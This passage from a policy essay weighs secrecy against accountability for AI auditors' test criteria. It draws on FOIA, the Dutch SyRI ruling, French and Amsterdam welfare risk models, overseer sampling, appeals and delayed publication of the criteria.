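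The exemption would fit only some AI auditors. FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to get METR's or Apollo's internal files, though copies they give to an agency may be open to requests. The records must also serve law enforcement. That includes civil enforcement, such as tax audits, but the current federal review is voluntary and so involves little enforcement. The government did not list 7(E) among its reasons for withholding the framework.

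If Congress made the review compulsory, FOIA Exemption 7(E) would probably cover the test items, the pass marks and any plan for choosing which models to review. The exemption would be harder to apply to facts such as which agency runs the review or how long it takes, because knowing them doesn't help a developer evade anything.

But an auditor shouldn't treat the exemption as a guide to good policy, because its only test is whether disclosure would help people get around the law. A court applying it doesn't weigh that risk against the chance that the agency's method is biased or useless, so an agency can be entitled to hide a method that doesn't work.

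### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

The Dutch government lost a court case in 2020 because it had kept a risk model secret without giving anyone an adequate way to check it. The system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), looked for welfare, tax and labor fraud. It combined data government bodies already held, including records of people's work, benefits, debts and housing. A processing bureau replaced the names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. It then restored the names of the people the model had flagged and sent them to government analysts, who decided whom to report as worth investigating. The law didn't require the government to tell people it had flagged them.

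The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behavior to avoid detection. It withheld both even from the judges. It told the judges that the system was fairly simple, but gave them nothing they could use to verify this.

The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the law incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The law had to balance the system's benefits fairly against the intrusion, and the judges found it too opaque and too hard to check to meet that standard. People couldn't find out what the government had inferred about them, so they couldn't contest it. The state had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighborhoods, and the judges couldn't rule out that the system discriminated against people who were poor or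 had an immigrant background.

The judges didn't order the state to publish the model. They found the secrecy unacceptable because the law provided too few safeguards to compensate for it, such as a thorough independent review beforehand. The state did not appeal. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI hadn't uncovered a single case of fraud, so the state may have been keeping secret a system that didn't work.

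The judgment doesn't directly apply to AI audits, because a language model has no private life and a company has a much weaker claim to one than a welfare recipient does. But a judge might well make the same complaint about an AI auditor that asked to be trusted without showing anyone its method.

### Risk models that outsiders got to see

France's family benefits agency also refused to release the current version of the model it uses to choose households for checks, fearing that fraudsters would exploit it. But it had to hand over older versions, and in 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two that the agency had used between 2010 and 2018. The code showed that a low income, unemployment or an address in a poor neighborhood raised a household's score. The next year, 15 organizations challenged the system in France's highest administrative court.

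Amsterdam was more open about a model it built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists access to the model and its test results, and in 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published their findings. The first version wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background. The city's engineers adjusted the training data, but the city dropped the model after the new version wrongly flagged Dutch people and women too often instead in a live trial.

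Neither case shows whether people would game a live model after publication, because the French code was out of date and Amsterdam had already abandoned its model. Italy's sector studies are better evidence about gaming. The French case does show that an old version can be enough to start a serious argument about bias. Amsterdam found the problem itself by comparing wrongful flags across groups, which it could have done without publishing anything.

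### Stronger audit powers instead of publication

Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, argues in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* that governments often disclose algorithms to the wrong people. He distinguishes "audit transparency", which lets regulators examine a system's design, data and results, from "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people the system judges. Like the legal scholars who proposed a test for secrecy, he worries about gaps between what a system measures and what it is supposed to achieve. He thinks operational transparency is too risky when such a gap exists and the people being judged have strong incentives and the technical skill to exploit it.

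Credit scores meet these conditions, and an industry has developed to raise people's scores without making them more likely to repay. Frontier AI developers seem to meet the conditions even more clearly, since they have more money and skill than almost anyone else who faces an audit.

Where the conditions hold, Talbert would give independent auditors the power to inspect private systems, make companies report bad outcomes to regulators, and let individuals challenge decisions. Researchers could examine the details in secure facilities, as they already do with confidential census data. He accepts that people deserve to know that an algorithm judged them and what general kinds of information it used.

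One objection to secret criteria is that the public needs to see them because regulators may not do their job. Talbert replies that publication only moves enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the results, and that strengthening the regulators is better.

This is a good argument against publishing an AI auditor's test items, but it assumes that somebody independent can inspect them. In the dispute over the US framework, the government is keeping the secret. Audit transparency there would mean showing the framework to a body that doesn't answer to the officials who wrote it, such as a congressional committee, an inspector general or the GAO. Until one of them has examined it, telling the public to rely on oversight is a weak answer. The argument also doesn't justify the current arrangement, in which the framework is secret from the public but known to the largest developers, who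 have the strongest incentive to game it.

### An overseer who sees everything

An overseer cleared to see secret material can check an auditor for error, bias, favoritism and idleness, as long as it sees the criteria, the test items, the models' raw responses, the staff's working hours and the auditor's messages to developers. It can then publish its conclusions without revealing the criteria.

The overseer will have to check a sample of audits, and a purely random sample is better at finding widespread problems than occasional favors. Suppose an auditor does 40 audits a year and the overseer re-marks ten at random. If the auditor did eight of the 40 badly, the overseer has a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. If the auditor went easy on just two models from a friendly developer, the chance of picking at least one of those is only 44%. So the overseer should also pick some cases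 deliberately, such as narrow passes and models from any developer that has recently hired the auditor's staff.

An overseer can miss things for the same reasons as an auditor. It may lack the expertise to notice that a test of biological knowledge is too easy, or become friendly with the people it checks. The public can't see a secret overseer's evidence either, so the problem of trusting the auditor partly becomes one of trusting the overseer. It helps if someone other than the auditor appoints and pays the overseer, and if the overseer can publish a disagreement without the auditor's permission.

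### Statistics that don't give away the rule

An auditor can publish how many models it examined, how many days it spent on each, how many failed, and how often the overseer disagreed with its grading. These figures would make it hard for an auditor to hide that it does very little, but developers would learn almost nothing from them about how to pass.

Statistics are less useful for explaining a result. Suppose 18 of 20 models from large companies pass, but only five of ten from small ones. If size made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. The auditor may be favoring large companies, or those companies' models may be safer. To find out, the overseer could have someone mark the responses again without knowing which company's model wrote them.

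Small numbers also create a privacy problem. If only one open-source developer took part this year, publishing the pass rate for open-source developers would reveal that developer's result. The auditor can combine several years or merge groups, but flaws will then take longer to notice.

The US government has moved away from even this kind of openness. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its reports. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, said that without the framework or the evaluations, the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good or even relevant. Statistics about the process wouldn't fully address her concern, because a useless test can produce a reasonable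 pass rate. The overseer would have to assess the test itself and publish its opinion.

### Reasons and appeals

Besides the topic a model failed on, the auditor should tell the developer which version it tested and with which safety filters. The developer can then spot factual mistakes that an overseer might miss, such as a test of an old version. If the details are classified, the auditor can give them only to cleared staff. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, points out that most staff at AI companies lack clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they are training falls under the review. The auditor should also write a summary that uncleared engineers can read.

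The US no-fly list is a precedent. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that people on the list had no adequate way to challenge their inclusion, partly because the government wouldn't tell them why they were on it. The government changed its procedure so that US citizens and permanent residents can learn whether they are on the list and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons.

An appeal is useful only if the people who hear it can see the secret criteria and overturn the result. In some national security cases, British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who argue for the affected person in closed hearings but usually can't discuss the secret evidence with that person. A special advocate for an AI developer could look at the failed requests and question how they were marked, but might miss a technical mistake without help from the developer's engineers.

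Appeals also need a deadline and a rule for what happens while they are pending. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that nobody knows what happens if the 30-day federal review ends before the government has finished testing, or while it still disagrees with the developer over how to fix a problem. A developer might also appeal just to learn the pass mark, so the panel should explain its decision by topic rather than by score.

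A bigger limitation is that developers appeal only when they fail. Suppose an auditor wrongly fails four models and wrongly passes four others. It will hear about the first four but probably never about the rest. If it adjusts its criteria after every successful appeal, it will gradually become more lenient, much as Barr expects public comments to weaken the Fed's stress tests. To balance this, the overseer should review about as many passes as the appeals panel reviews failures, and let customers, employees and rival developers send it evidence that a model shouldn't have passed.

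Companies outside the scheme are harder to help, because a firm that the government didn't choose as a trusted partner may not know it was considered. It needs to know the selection criteria and have a way to apply before it can get a decision to appeal.

### Releasing the criteria later

An auditor can promise to publish all its criteria and the reasons for its decisions after a fixed delay, much as test makers release retired questions. Outsiders can then check work that only the overseer could see at the time.

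The delay should depend on how soon the criteria go out of date. If the auditor replaces its test items every quarter, publishing them after a year gives developers little help with the current test. A delay offers much less protection for a rule that hardly changes, because a pass mark of 10 failures in 200 is just as useful to a developer a year later if the auditor still uses it. The auditor then has to change the rule before the publication date or accept that it will become public.

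The auditor must release its secret criteria automatically on a set date, because an auditor with something to hide can always find a reason to delay. It should also publish a cryptographic hash of the criteria on the day they take effect, as with a secret draw, so that it can't improve them unnoticed before release. The overseer can approve exceptions for items that will always be dangerous to reveal.

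Protect Democracy argues that the US framework's records lose their value within weeks, because developers keep releasing new models and the government applies the rules again each time. If the records were released after a year, outsiders might discover that the government had wrongly cleared a model, but millions of people could already have used it. Delayed release is therefore reasonable for test items and pass marks, but not for the basic procedure, which developers and legislators need while it is in force.
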